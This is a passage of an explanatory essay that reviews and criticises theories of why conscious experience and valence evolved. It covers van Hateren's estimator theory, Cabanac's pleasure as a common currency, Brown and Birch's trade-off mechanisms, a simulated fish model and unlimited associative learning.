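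Another prediction is that an animal's behaviour should become more variable when its apparent fitness falls. Researchers could test this by making the animal's surroundings seem better or worse without changing how well it is actually doing. But many other theories of learning also imply that animals explore more when their current behaviour brings little reward. Even a clear result would concern only the first part of van Hateren's theory, which does not involve experience.

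Evidence that the thalamus matters for experience would not be enough to confirm this account either, because the thalamus has a different role in other theories. *Dendritic integration theory* (Bachmann, Suzuki and Aru, 2020) proposes that the thalamus controls how certain cells in the cortex combine separate streams of information.

### Whether the accuracy of an estimate is a separate cause

Inverting an estimate is just a calculation, and there is no obvious reason to expect a calculation to involve a feeling. Van Hateren therefore argues that the mechanism adds a new kind of cause. The argument starts with the accuracy of the fitness estimate, which van Hateren calls C. If C increases, the organism's fitness will gradually increase too, as in the table. C therefore counts as a cause by a test scientists often use, which is to change one thing and see whether another changes.

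But C would pass the same test in a thermostat. If someone puts the thermostat's thermometer in a cold draught, its readings will be too low and the room will get too warm. The thermometer's accuracy affects the room's temperature, yet nobody thinks this accuracy exists in addition to the thermometer, the heater and the air. Van Hateren accepts this for systems in which every event has a sufficient cause. Accuracy in such a system is at most "weakly emergent", meaning that it may be surprising but simulating the parts would reproduce its effects.

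Van Hateren claims "strong emergence" for organisms, meaning that C can do things that do not follow from what the parts do. The difference is supposed to come from chance, because C affects fitness only through a long series of random changes. The outcome of each change is undetermined until it happens, and each one alters the probabilities of the next. If someone rebuilt the organism and its environment exactly as they had been, their history would unfold differently. One could record all the random events and replay them, but van Hateren calls this "cheating", because the replayed events would no longer be random.

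If this is right, physical causes do not account for everything that happens, as van Hateren explicitly concludes. The premise that an animal's physical workings are sufficient to cause everything it does would then be false, and experience could affect behaviour without being an ordinary physical cause.

However, being unable to reproduce a particular history does not mean that it has a new cause. Nobody can predict when a radium atom will decay, but physics gives the chance that it will decay within a year, and that chance depends only on the physical world. Similarly, the probability of every possible history of the organism with two forms follows from its chances of leaving each form, and so does the entire effect of accuracy in the table. Given those probabilities, which history occurs is a matter of luck, and C does not determine it.

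Van Hateren replies that causation and chance are so entangled in an actual organism that nobody could separate them, even in principle. Most systems that involve chance are not like this, because their random events do not keep altering the probabilities of later ones. He may be right, in which case it would be impossible to say how much of an organism's success was due to the accuracy of its estimate and how much to luck. But being unable to separate physical causes from chance does not show that anything else is present.

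The simulations raise a further problem, because the population that used estimates won even without random mutations. In the competitions between populations, the program used random numbers only for the environment and spread each population over neighbouring types according to a fixed formula. At that time, van Hateren described the model as agnostic about the source and nature of randomness.

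The benefit to fitness does not seem to require truly random events. Two animals that varied their behaviour in the same way, one by true chance and the other by a deterministic process too complicated to predict, would do equally well, so selection could not favour one over the other. If only the first had the special cause, and therefore feelings, those feelings would have given it no advantage.

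Van Hateren accepts that the theory would be harder to defend if physics is fully deterministic. He expects the randomness in organisms to come from the movements of small numbers of molecules, which quantum events may influence. If he is right about the physics, true chance exists, but the theory also needs that chance to make a difference.

### From a distinct cause to a feeling

If van Hateren is right about C, it would exist in any organism that adjusts its variability to its estimated fitness, but he does not believe that all such organisms feel something. C has no definite location, because fitness depends on things scattered throughout the organism's environment. The inversion is supposed to change this, because an inverted component exists entirely within the brain. He therefore thinks the second stage produces a distinct, localized cause, rather like a small object that briefly appears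 in the brain. He finds it plausible that the brain's owner senses this cause, and that what they sense is experience.

Van Hateren acknowledges that this last step is a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of the theory. It is unclear what "sense" means here. If it means that some neurons respond to the inverted component, that doesn't explain feeling, because brains detect many things without any feeling. If it means that the animal feels the component, the theory assumes the feeling it is meant to explain.

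Van Hateren sometimes instead identifies experience with the inverted component, so that nothing has to sense it. This avoids the ambiguity, but like the claim that pain is a neural state, it leaves unexplained why the state feels like anything. Being distinct and localized does not help explain this, since a whirlpool is both and can pull a boat under, yet we have no reason to think that it feels anything.

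An earlier version had a similar gap. In *Consciousness Results when Communication Modifies the Form of Self-Estimated Fitness* (2014), van Hateren proposed that animals have experiences when communication changes how they estimate their fitness. The first case may have been the bond between a mother and her infant, in which each comes to treat the other's welfare as important to its own. He supported the idea with an analogy from physics, where a changing electric field produces a magnetic field. But physicists can measure the two fields separately and have equations that connect them, whereas nobody has a comparable way of measuring experience separately from the brain.

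Van Hateren lists the 2014 paper as superseded by the later theory (*Publications by Hans van Hateren*). The later version improves on it by describing a specific calculation and suggesting where in the brain to look for it. Van Hateren broadened the idea of fitness in *Extensive fitness and human cooperation* (2015) and brought the theory together in a 2022 book, *The estimator theory of life and mind*. Almost all the published work on the theory appears to be van Hateren's own, so it has had little of the outside criticism that better-known theories have received.

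The theory does better at explaining why experiences differ. According to van Hateren, the quality of an experience depends on which component of fitness the brain is estimating and what role that component plays. He uses this to reject a well-known thought experiment in which a man called Tom sees red where others see green but behaves just as they do. If red plays the same role in Tom's estimate of his fitness as in everyone else's, it must look the same to him.

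The same reasoning would rule out pain-pleasure inverts, and so explain the match James noticed between harm and bad feelings, but only if a component's role fixes how it feels. Someone who can imagine Tom will not accept that. Van Hateren answers that people are no longer free to imagine such cases once there is a valid and accepted explanation of experience. This is a reasonable general rule, but it cannot support an explanation that nobody has yet confirmed.

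### What experience would be for

Van Hateren holds that experience has the same benefits as the inversion, since neither can occur without the other. On this view, an animal could not invert its estimates without feeling anything, so selection never favored animals with feelings over animals that made the inversion without them. If experience is identical to the inversion, it is an adaptation for communication. But if the inversion merely causes experience, then experience could be a by-product, and everything van Hateren says about the usefulness of communicating would still be true.

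Van Hateren believes the inversion alone is not enough for experience. A computer could calculate the 4.975 in the earlier example, but it has no fitness to estimate, so he thinks it would feel nothing unless it were a living thing that reproduced and evolved. On his view, experience depends on an organism's relation to natural selection as well as on what its brain does.

In the theory, experience also affects behaviour slowly. Conscious cycles gradually change how an animal estimates its fitness, which affects how much its habits vary and so which ones last. Quick decisions must rely on existing dispositions. Pain would therefore not make someone pull their hand off a stove, which fits with people pulling away before they feel it. But pain also seems to make people do things within seconds, such as run cold water over the burn. Van Hateren would have to say that they were already disposed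 to do this.

Van Hateren concludes that if a species has no use for communicating parts of its fitness estimate, its members feel nothing, including pain. Such an animal might still protect a wound and avoid whatever caused it, but it would not suffer.

As a rough test of whether an animal has feelings, van Hateren suggests trying to build a wordless rapport with it. This is easy with many mammals and birds, and seems impossible with worms and social insects. But success may depend more on how much the animal resembles us than on whether it has feelings. Birds lack a mammal-like cortex, so some other loop in their brains would have to do the inverting.

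Honeybees are a difficult case, because they cooperate closely with their relatives and tell them where to find food. Van Hateren thinks their dance is a fixed sign that other bees use as information, and that it does not convey any part of the dancer's estimate of its fitness. The behaviour alone does not establish this, so researchers would have to find out how a bee's brain produces the dance.

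Van Hateren does not rule out that some other mechanism could also produce experience, so good evidence of pain in a solitary animal would not completely refute the theory. But it would show that communication is not the only reason experience evolved.

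## Pleasure and pain as a common scale for competing needs

In van Hateren's theory, experience changes behaviour only slowly, but animals must make many decisions quickly. Fitch and colleagues imagine an animal that is thirsty, hungry and threatened by a predator all at once. It can do only one thing at a time, and its needs differ in kind. Thirst reflects a change in the animal's blood, while the animal may see the predator only as a shape in the grass.

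One solution is to convert all the needs into a single quantity, which biologists call a "common currency", as prices let a shopper compare bread with an umbrella. According to *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, this quantity has to be a continuous scale of how good or bad the animal expects each option to be overall, and has to represent how much better one option is than another.

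Suppose a rat can go out for seeds, go to a stream or stay in its nest. The seeds are worth 6, the water 5 and the warmth of the nest 1. The cold takes 1 off the value of either trip. Danger takes off another 3 on the way to the seeds, but only 1 on the way to the stream.

| Situation | Seeds | Stream | Nest | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 6 − 1 − 3 = 2 | 5 − 1 − 1 = 3 | 1 | Stream |
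| Hungrier: seeds are worth 9 | 9 − 1 − 3 = 5 | 5 − 1 − 1 = 3 | 1 | Seeds |
| Colder: going out loses 4 to the cold, and the nest is worth 4 | 6 − 4 − 3 = −1 | 5 − 4 − 1 = 0 | 4 | Nest |

With a common scale, a change in one need is enough to change what the rat does, and the rat needs no special rule for comparing hunger with cold. An animal with ten needs would require 45 rules to compare every pair separately, but only ten conversions to a common scale. Separate rules could also produce circular preferences, such as food over water, water over warmth and warmth over food. Ranking the outcomes within each need would not be enough either, because a rat might rank seeds above no seeds and safety above danger but still have no way to tell whether these seeds are worth this danger.

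### Pleasure as the currency

The biologists David McFarland and Richard Sibly argued in the 1970s that animals need a common currency to compare competing needs. The physiologist Michel Cabanac argued in *Pleasure the common currency* (1992) that this currency is pleasure, and that animals settle conflicts between their motivations by maximizing it, with displeasure counting against it.

Pleasure can only serve as a common scale if the pleasantness of a thing depends on how much the body needs it. Cabanac (1979), in *Sensory pleasure*, distinguished between a sensation's quality, such as warmth, its intensity, and its pleasantness. Pleasantness can reverse even when the stimulus stays the same. People enjoy a warm stimulus when their bodies are too cold and a cold one when they are too hot. Pleasantness therefore depends on the state of the body as well as the temperature of the stimulus.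 But this example involves only one need, and a common scale also has to compare different needs.

Cabanac tested this by making people trade one discomfort against another. In an experiment described in *Levels of Valence*, people walking on a treadmill separately rated the discomfort in their chest and legs. In another session, the experimenters set either the slope or the speed, and the walkers chose the other. The walkers chose combinations that kept the sum of their earlier ratings low. For example, someone who had rated a slow, steep walk 3 for the chest and 5 for the legs would prefer a faster, flatter one rated 5 and 2, because its total is 7 rather than 8.

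With J. Leblanc, Cabanac also set fatigue against cold in hour-long treadmill sessions. In some sessions the experimenters fixed the room temperature and the subject chose the slope, and in others they fixed the slope and the subject chose the temperature. Either way, the subject ended up with the same combinations of slope and temperature, with steeper slopes in colder rooms. We would expect this consistency if the subject weighed fatigue and cold on a single scale. However, climbing also warms the body, so the subject may mostly have been regulating body temperature rather than balancing two separate needs.

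Money and pain have much less in common. Cabanac (1986), in *Money versus pain*, paid ten healthy men to sit against a wall without a seat, which makes the thighs hurt. Each man did this six times. In five sessions he earned 0.2, 0.5, 1.25, 3.125 or 7.8125 French francs for every 20 seconds he lasted, and in the other he received a lump sum. The pain started after 15 seconds on average, and the men's ratings of it then rose linearly with time.

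The time the men lasted rose with the logarithm of the pay. Each pay rate was 2.5 times the one before, so each step up added about the same number of seconds. Going from 0.2 to 0.5 francs, an increase of 0.3, added about as much time as going from 3.125 to 7.8125, an increase of almost 4.7.

A simple model shows how a common scale could produce this. If pain grows by k units a second after the first 15 seconds, and a man stands up when the pain equals the value u(m) that he places on pay at rate m, then:

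k(t − 15) = u(m)

t = 15 + u(m)/k

Here t is how long he lasts. Since t rose with the logarithm of the pay, u(m) must have too. Each extra franc was therefore worth less than the one before, as Cabanac also concluded. But this value is inferred from how long the men lasted, so the model would have fitted almost any smooth result. The curve might also have flattened because tired thigh muscles fail regardless of pay.

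The treadmill ratings are better evidence, because the walkers gave them before they chose. But they don't show that the walkers chose by comparing feelings, because an unconscious estimate of strain could have produced both the ratings and the choices. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* (2026) similarly points out that Cabanac's proposal offers an explanation of such choices but doesn't show that they all involve conscious pleasure.

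### Trade-offs over a lifetime

In *Health, Agency, and the Evolution of Consciousness*, the philosopher Walter Veit (2022) tries to explain why animals came to need a felt scale. Veit argues that experience evolved to deal with "pathological complexity", meaning the complexity of the trade-offs an organism has to manage over its life, not disease. Veit would measure this complexity by the number of variables and constraints in the problem of finding the organism's best strategy.

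The idea comes from life-history theory, the branch of biology that studies how organisms divide their time and energy between growth, survival and reproduction. Energy that a fish puts into eggs this year cannot help it grow, and a larger fish could lay more eggs next year. In the version of the theory that Veit uses, the best action also depends on the organism's current state:

V(x, t) = max [b(a) + s(a) × V(x′, t + 1)]

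V(x, t) is the number of offspring that an animal in state x can still expect at time t. For each action a, b(a) is the number of offspring it produces now, s(a) is the animal's chance of surviving it, and x′ is the state it leaves the animal in. "Max" means the animal takes the action with the highest total.

Suppose a small bird needs 2 units of fat to survive a winter night, and can expect 4 offspring in spring if it survives. One hour of daylight remains. Feeding would add 1 unit of fat but carries a 5 percent chance of being killed by a hawk, while resting is safe and uses no fat. A bird with 2 units should rest, because it can expect 4 offspring if it rests and 0.95 × 4 = 3.8 if it feeds. A bird with 1 unit should feed, because it can expect 3.8 offspring if it feeds and none if it rests. If the birds act on hunger and fear, hunger has to outweigh fear only in the bird with 1 unit.

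With ten possible levels of fat, this calculation covers ten states. If water, temperature, injury and breeding condition also have ten levels each, there are 100,000 states, and the best action in each may change with the hour and the season. No bird could work out the best action for all of them. Veit proposes that valence evolved as a common currency that reflects "the fitness values of alternative actions", as Mikhalevich quotes him. The feelings could match these values only roughly, as long as animals whose feelings matched them more closely left more descendants.

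Veit dates the origin of experience to the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago, when animals with complex, mobile bodies became common. He also argues that the first experiences were evaluative. *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness* had proposed five ways in which the experience of different animals can vary: the richness of what they perceive, the richness of their feelings of good and bad, how unified their experience is at one moment, how unified it is over time, and their sense of self. Veit considers each as a possible starting point for experience and chooses feelings of good and bad.

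An oak also has a complicated life history. For centuries it divides its resources between wood, roots, acorns and defences against insects, presumably without feeling anything. Veit could reply that animals must also control a body that can move in many ways from one second to the next. That is a good reason to think animals need fast evaluation, but it does not explain why the evaluation is felt. If feeling merely accompanies the evaluation, it is a by-product.

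### Feelings as commands

In *The Edge of Sentience*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2024) defends the view that valence is a command. If it were only information about what is good or bad for an animal, something else would have to turn that information into action. On Birch's view, a pleasant experience contains an instruction that amounts to "get more of this!" and an unpleasant one contains the opposite instruction. "This" refers to the experience itself, so the ache of a sprained ankle commands the walker to reduce the ache, and taking a painkiller obeys the command just as well as resting the ankle does.

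Commands can conflict, and the view does not by itself explain which one an animal follows. If hunger is a command to go out and fear is a command to stay, the animal needs to compare their strengths, so the view still requires a common scale.

According to Mikhalevich, Carruthers prefers the representational view of valence because it is simpler. Carruthers argues that valence has kept its role in decisions because it carries reliable information about what is good for the animal. A theory that treats valence as a command therefore has to include this information too, while the representational view needs only the information. Mikhalevich replies that a simpler theory is not necessarily more likely to be true. The two views may also be more similar than they seem, because a command whose strength regularly matches the seriousness of an injury already carries information about the injury.

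According to Carruthers, a command of this kind, unlike a representation of value, is always felt. But it is not obvious that only a feeling can contain a command. A program can contain an instruction to increase a particular number, and no one supposes that the program feels anything.

### Weighing feelings and being pushed by them

The introduction by Fitch and colleagues describes a more recent article by Simon Brown and Birch as following Cabanac's lead. The article itself is more cautious. Brown and Birch (2025), in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, list seven ways in which an animal could settle a conflict between needs, and only some of them involve comparing feelings. A hiker with a sore foot, who must either rest or walk on to a hut where dinner is waiting, can illustrate all seven:

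| Mechanism | How the hiker decides | Does feeling play a part? |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious deliberation | Considers the pain and the hunger along with other facts, and reasons about what to do | Yes |
| Automatic affective competition | Feels both at once, and the stronger feeling wins | Yes |
| Attention capture | The pain and the hunger compete before either is conscious, and the hiker feels and acts on only the winner | Yes |
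| Affectively learned habit | Does what past pleasure and pain have taught | Yes, during the learning |
| Unconscious capture | One unfelt state suppresses the other | No |
| Unconsciously learned habit | Does what an unfelt reward signal has taught | No |
| Fixed decision rule | Follows an inborn rule | No |

Cabanac's theory is closest to the second mechanism. Brown and Birch question whether this mechanism is the usual one, because pain often makes it harder to weigh options. Someone who has just stubbed a toe doesn't seem to compare the pain calmly with the importance of an appointment. Someone choosing between medical treatments would probably choose better if they had learned of the problem from a scan than if they were in pain.

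In experiments, pain makes people worse at telling high tones from low ones, and at reporting whether the letter on a screen matches the one they saw two letters earlier. People in pain also take more risks, prefer immediate rewards to later ones, and put too much weight on stopping present pain over avoiding future pain. If pain were simply a value on a common scale for comparing needs, it would be odd for it to interfere so much with the comparison.

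Brown and Birch suggest that feelings may belong to an older way of making decisions, one that drives the animal to act without requiring clear thought. For example, as the cold becomes more severe, an animal might feel a stronger urge to leave a sweet drink. This could be faster than deliberation yet more flexible than a reflex, and it might be the only option for animals that cannot deliberate. The proposal fits the evidence about pain better than Cabanac's does, but it involves a different function for feeling, which is to take control of attention.

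An animal that follows its strongest need can choose differently from one that adds up all its needs. Suppose hunger pulls a rat out of its nest with a strength of 5, while fear and cold each hold it back with a strength of 3. The rat goes out if the strongest need wins, but stays if the needs add up, because fear and cold together have a strength of 6. In the treadmill experiment, the discomfort in the chest and legs added up, which supports Cabanac's view for mild discomforts that people have time to consider, though severe pain may work differently.

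### A simulated fish with three needs

Budaev, Giske and Eliassen (2018), in *AHA*, describe a computer model in which needs compete in this way. It simulates a population of fish that eat plankton. The plankton rise towards the surface at night and sink during the day, so the fish have to follow them. Light helps the fish find food but also helps predators find the fish. A predator is less likely to pick any particular fish when others are nearby, but the others eat the same food.

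Each fish has three "survival circuits", for hunger, fear and reproduction. At every step, the program does the following:

1. It converts what the fish perceives, including the state of its own body, into signals. The fish's genes determine how strongly each signal responds.
2. It combines the signals that belong to each circuit into one number, the strength of that motivation. Age or hormones can change this number, for instance by suppressing reproduction in young fish.
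3. The motivations compete, and the winner becomes the state of the whole fish.
4. This state determines what the fish does next. It also weakens perceptions that have nothing to do with it, so a frightened fish barely notices food.

A fish that switched between feeding and fleeing every moment would do neither well. In the model, a new state must therefore be stronger than the current one to replace it, and by a larger margin when the current state is weak. To use invented numbers, it might take a fear of at least 3 to replace a hunger of 2, while a fear of 8.2 might replace a hunger of 8. A very hungry fish can therefore still react quickly when a predator appears. If nothing replaces the current state, it gradually fades, so the fish doesn't get stuck in it.

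In the version Budaev and colleagues use as their main example, the fish also evaluate actions before performing them. The program feeds the expected result of each action back through the survival circuits and chooses the action that should produce the least negative arousal. This closely resembles Feldman's account of planning. It also simplifies the problem, because the fish have to predict only a few internal states, not everything that might happen around them. Natural selection has solved the rest of the problem by adjusting the genes over many generations.

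The model shows how a common scale could come to track fitness without any animal calculating fitness. A fish whose genes make hunger too strong relative to fear is likely to feed in bright water and be eaten, while one whose genes make hunger too weak starves. The genes that remain produce a workable balance between seeking food and avoiding danger. But Budaev and colleagues built the circuits and the competition into the program, so the model cannot show that evolution would have produced this design rather than another.

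It also gives no reason to think that a scale has to be felt. Budaev and colleagues call the evaluation of possible actions "elementary self-awareness", but they are describing a calculation. Hunger, fear and arousal are numbers in a Fortran program, which would run the same way if they were named A, B and C. Brown and Birch would presumably class the basic competition as unconscious capture.

### What feeling could add

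A defender of Cabanac can reply that pleasure and pain are the common scale as it operates in a living brain, just as pain may be a neural state. Asking what feeling contributes beyond the scale would then be a mistake. But the simulated fish also have a working scale. Either they feel something, which few people would accept, or the scale produces feeling only when it has some further property. The defender would have to say what this property is and why natural selection favoured it.

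Another reply is that feeling makes evaluation more flexible. According to *The value of consciousness* (2025), natural selection favoured basic feelings because they indicate what is good or bad for the organism. Many other processes can then use this information, including learning, categorising things and trading one need against another. An animal that finds a new fruit pleasant could, for example, remember where it grew, look for similar fruits and accept some danger to get more.

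This describes the advantage of access, meaning that a value is widely available in the brain, but access does not necessarily involve experience. Showing that feeling helps would require comparing a felt signal with an unfelt one that reached the same processes. Mikhalevich mentions Johannes Mahr and Bob Fischer's speculation that animals may learn things about value by feeling it that they could not learn from an unfelt representation. If so, feeling would make a real difference, but this is only a possibility so far.

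*The function(s) of consciousness revisited* (2026) suggests, explicitly as a conjecture, that conscious valence might reduce the number of connections needed to share information between parts of the brain. But a central hub could save connections even if the signal it carried was unfelt. Ten circuits need 45 links if each pair has its own, but only ten if they all connect to a hub.

Evidence from people could help, since researchers can sometimes show a picture so briefly that a person reacts to it without reporting having seen it. Producing unconscious pleasure or pain is much harder, because researchers have no reliable way to separate conscious from unconscious feelings and do not agree that unconscious ones exist. Brown and Birch know of no one who has tested whether people can trade one need against another equally well without consciousness.

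### Choices that follow no single scale

Some choices do not involve a common currency. Certain parasitic wasps, which lay their eggs in caterpillars or aphids, have to decide when to leave one group of hosts and look for another. Brown and Birch describe a rule that some of these species follow, in which the chance of leaving depends on how many hosts the wasp has met in the current group. The rule works well on average, although the wasp does not compare the value of staying with the value of going. Much of what people do out of habit may also involve no such comparison.

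Even when people compare pain with money, the price they put on pain varies. *The Price of Pain and the Value of Suffering*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a study in which volunteers could pay to avoid electric shocks. They offered more to avoid a shock when it was stronger than those they had recently felt, and the amount also depended on the money they had just received, not on their wealth. In *The price of pain*, Slimani, Rainville and Roy (2018) gave 90 people offers that combined money with shocks to the ankle. Their later results showed that the price of avoiding pain depended partly on the range of sums on offer. It also rose faster than the pain itself, so people would pay more to avoid one extra point on the pain scale when the pain was already severe.

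This is a problem for the idea that each pain has a fixed value, but a common scale can still exist if the values on it change with the circumstances. A more serious alternative is that people have no such scale and only rank each thing among others they remember. A shock with a strength of 5 would then seem bad after shocks of 1 to 4, because it is worse than all of them, and mild after shocks of 6 to 9.

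Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by changing how much the shocks differ in strength without changing their ranking. After shocks of 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 4.9, a shock of 5 is still the worst of the five. If people only rank shocks, they should pay as much to avoid it as they would after the series from 1 to 4. If they use a scale of magnitudes that adjusts to recent experience, they should probably pay less, because the shock is hardly worse than the others.

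Brown and Birch suggest looking for exchange rates that differ between situations. If pain works partly by capturing attention, present pain should usually have more influence than remembered pain, so an animal should demand a larger reward to put up with heat it feels now than with heat it only remembers. But people do not always follow this pattern. Some choose a stronger pain now over a weaker one later to avoid the dread of waiting.

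## Experience in learning and as a goal of action

A common scale lets an animal choose between things whose value it already knows, but much of what it encounters is new. Some theories therefore give experience a role in learning. Fitch and colleagues call this a prospective function, because the benefit comes later, when the animal uses what it has learned. Other theories start from the fact that people, and perhaps other animals, seek some experiences for their own sake, even when those experiences don't help them survive or reproduce.

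### Learning about new combinations

When a rat learns that a light predicts food, it links one simple stimulus to one outcome. The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka think that experience evolved together with a much more powerful form of learning, which they call "unlimited associative learning". Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, describe five abilities that distinguish it from simpler kinds:

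1. The animal can learn about a compound of several features, such as a black-and-yellow buzzing object with a particular smell.
2. The compound can be new to the animal, with no inborn or previously learned meaning.
3. The animal can link new things to things it has already learned about, and so build up long chains.
4. It can link a stimulus to an outcome that comes only after the stimulus has ended.
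5. It can quickly change the value it gives to a stimulus or an action when circumstances change.

Suppose a young bird tries four kinds of insect, with these invented results:

| | Silent | Buzzing |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Bitter beetle, −1 | Edible fly, +3 |
| Striped | Edible fly, +3 | Wasp, −10 |

If the bird learned one value for stripes and another for buzzing and added them, it could not value all four insects correctly. The two flies have one set of stripes and one buzz between them, and so do the beetle and the wasp, so adding would give both pairs the same total value. But the flies are worth 6 together, and the beetle and the wasp −11. To eat both flies and avoid the wasp, the bird has to learn the values of combinations of stripes and buzzing.

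The other abilities build on this. If the bird often sees wasps around a hollow tree, it can start to avoid the tree, although the tree has never hurt it. It can connect the wasp with a pain that begins after the buzzing has stopped. If a hawk starts hunting where the edible flies gather, the bird can quickly stop going there.

The learning is "unlimited" in the sense that no animal could live long enough to form every possible link. Thirty features that can each be present or absent make more than a billion combinations, and a bird that learned one combination every second would need 34 years to learn them all.

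### A marker of experience

Ginsburg and Jablonka treat this kind of learning as a "transition marker" of experience, not as its definition. The idea of a transition marker comes from research on the origin of life. Biologists disagree about what life is, but they largely agree on a list of capacities, such as metabolism, growth and reproduction, that are together sufficient for it. The chemist Tibor Gánti looked for a single property that requires the whole list, and proposed unlimited heredity, the capacity to form lineages that vary in open-ended ways. Viruses have this capacity, but only because they have living hosts.

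Birch and colleagues make a similar list for experience, with eight features: sharing information widely within the brain, binding features into objects, attending to some things over others, representing the world and one's own body, connecting events over time, evaluating them, controlling one's own actions, and distinguishing oneself from one's surroundings. They think most researchers would agree that an animal with all eight has experience, even if they disagree about which ones are necessary. The bird seems to need them all. For example, it has to bind the stripes to the buzzing, and to tell whether a leaf was moved by a wasp or by the bird itself.

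An animal can have experience without showing the marker, unlimited associative learning. Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, say that babies feel hunger before they have stored enough memories to learn in this way. Birch and colleagues also accept that people might build a computer that has this kind of learning but lacks many of the eight features. They compare such a computer to a virus, because it would owe its ability to its designers.

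The step from the eight features to experience is controversial. According to higher-order theories, an animal must also represent its own mental states to have experience. Birch and colleagues reply that nobody has given convincing evidence for this extra requirement. But even if they are right, they have shown only that animals that learn in this way have experience, which might accompany the eight features without helping the animals learn.

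Jablonka and Ginsburg answer that the processes behind these features constitute experience, so experience has whatever benefits the learning has. This is a version of the view that experience is a neural state. They acknowledge that some gap remains between their description of the brain and what an animal feels.

In their earlier *Experiencing*, Ginsburg and Jablonka suggest that feeling began as a by-product and later acquired a function. Even a jellyfish's nervous system is always active, and they compare this activity to white noise. A lasting need, such as a lack of food, gives the activity a distinctive pattern, which at first has no function. The pattern becomes useful once animals can remember associations. Suppose a crab has several times found food after noticing a certain vibration in the water. When it is hungry again, its brain reactivates traces of the food, the vibration and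 the route, and this combined state guides its search before it can smell any food.

If this is right, feeling is an exaptation, which would explain how experience could begin before it had any benefit. However, the memory traces could guide the crab whether or not it felt anything. Ginsburg and Jablonka also say they cannot pinpoint what turns sensory processing into experience.

### Changing inherited behaviour within a lifetime

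Lacalli also ties experience to memory but starts with a simpler animal. Natural selection can change an inborn response only over many generations. Ordinary conditioning is faster, but Lacalli argues that it operates within limits set by evolution. An animal that can recall what happened to it, and feel afraid as a result, can immediately interrupt an inborn sequence of actions.

An early mammal moving towards food might notice an odour that it once smelled during an attack. The memory would make it afraid, and the fear would slow or stop its approach. The fear only has to modify an action that is already under way, not start one. Because recalling the memory takes time, this works only if the action is slow enough. If the place cells for that spot become linked to the fear, the animal will feel afraid whenever it returns. Eventually its map of its home range would show how good or bad each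 place is, and it could choose the safest route.

This requires only one sense and one kind of correction, so it is a more plausible first function than unlimited associative learning as a whole. But the simulated rat that learned to avoid a shock zone also attached bad values to places, and those values were numbers. Lacalli concedes that unconscious mechanisms might control motivation just as well, and that it takes "something of a leap of faith" to suppose that experience has an advantage. Feelings might label memories so that the brain can find them more easily, or a memory might influence motivation more when the animal experiences it, but Lacalli has no argument for choosing between these possibilities.

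Lacalli has a better argument against the idea that experience is an accident. One or a few lucky mutations might have made a neural pathway conscious, but they would hardly have produced many different experiences, such as fear, cold and the smell of smoke. Lacalli concludes that selection must have separated these experiences gradually because each was useful. This argument faces the same objection as James's point about the precision of pain, since selection may have acted only on the neural signals.

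Lacalli's "species memory" has the same problem. The genes that build fear circuits carry information about dangers that killed or spared an animal's ancestors, so each generation can feel something like what its ancestors felt. But the genes that build an unfelt withdrawal reflex also carry this kind of information.

### Whether such learning needs feeling

A computer could solve the bird's problem by storing one number for each of the four insects. It is harder to establish whether an animal's brain could do so without feeling. *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, a review of Ginsburg and Jablonka's book, mentions evidence that people can learn a surprising amount from stimuli they do not consciously perceive.

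The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey thinks intelligent learning does not need experience. *Phenomenal consciousness* (Humphrey, 2025) describes a monkey called Helen, whose primary visual cortex had been surgically removed. She seemed completely blind at first, but after years of encouragement she could run around obstacles and pick up peanuts. People with similar damage often say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet correctly guess what is there, a condition called blindsight. Humphrey also cites research suggesting that monkeys with blindsight can learn associations and hold information in working memory.

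If monkeys with blindsight have no visual experience, an animal can learn about a cue it does not experience. But these monkeys still taste their rewards, and they might learn about a light only because the juice that follows it is pleasant. Blindsight therefore does not show that learning can happen without felt value.

Jablonka and Ginsburg predict that people with blindsight will fail at the demanding kinds of learning when the stimuli fall in the blind area, though they may manage simpler ones. In *The value of consciousness*, the psychologists Léa Moncoucy, Axel Cleeremans and colleagues cite experiments on people to argue that even learning which response to a single shape brings a reward requires awareness of the shape. They also conjecture that an animal has to feel a reward to make full use of it in controlling longer and more complex behaviour. A theory of learning needs this conjecture,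 but experiments that remove awareness of a shape do not test whether the reward has to be felt.

### Experiences worth having

In the accounts so far, experience is a means of learning about something else. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry (2022), in *Consciousness matters*, propose that experience also has intrinsic value, meaning that an organism can value it for its own sake. They begin with a slug that they presume has no experience and that values each food according to its nutrients. If the slug could also like or dislike a taste, it might prefer one of two equally nourishing foods, as people do when they choose between two wines with equal calories.

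Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry also compare a hospital meal with a drip. Both nourish the patient, but even a bad meal has a value that the drip lacks. A thought experiment from the philosopher Charles Siewert generalizes the point. Suppose someone offers you a large reward to become a zombie, so that you would keep your abilities and possessions but feel nothing. Most people would refuse, except perhaps to save a life or for something equally important. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry conclude that experience has value and therefore a function, since things with value typically guide behaviour.

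These examples are better evidence that people value experience than that experience has a function. A drip bypasses the tongue and nose as well as the experience of eating, so an unfelt reward signal from taste could also explain why patients prefer the meal. Refusing to become a zombie shows that people care about experience, but a zombie that behaved exactly as we do would also refuse, and would give the same reasons. More importantly, something can matter to a person without having helped anyone's ancestors survive.

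In their 2025 paper with Moncoucy and Krzysztof Dołęga, Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry add an evolutionary history in which feelings began as signals of what was good or bad for the organism. But from the organism's own point of view, pleasure is the reason to act, and eventually it can seek the pleasure without the benefit. They compare this to Goodhart's law in economics, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

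An animal that prefers sweeter fruit, for example, usually gets more energy, but it may also choose an artificial sweetener that contains none. Moncoucy and colleagues give masturbation and BASE jumping (parachuting from cliffs and buildings) as other cases of pursuing an experience apart from any benefit to fitness.

They accept that unconscious systems could, in principle, signal value and motivate action, but they argue that people aim at the experience itself. Someone who wants chocolate wants to taste it, not to stimulate opioid receptors in the brain. They take this as evidence that experience is more than a by-product.

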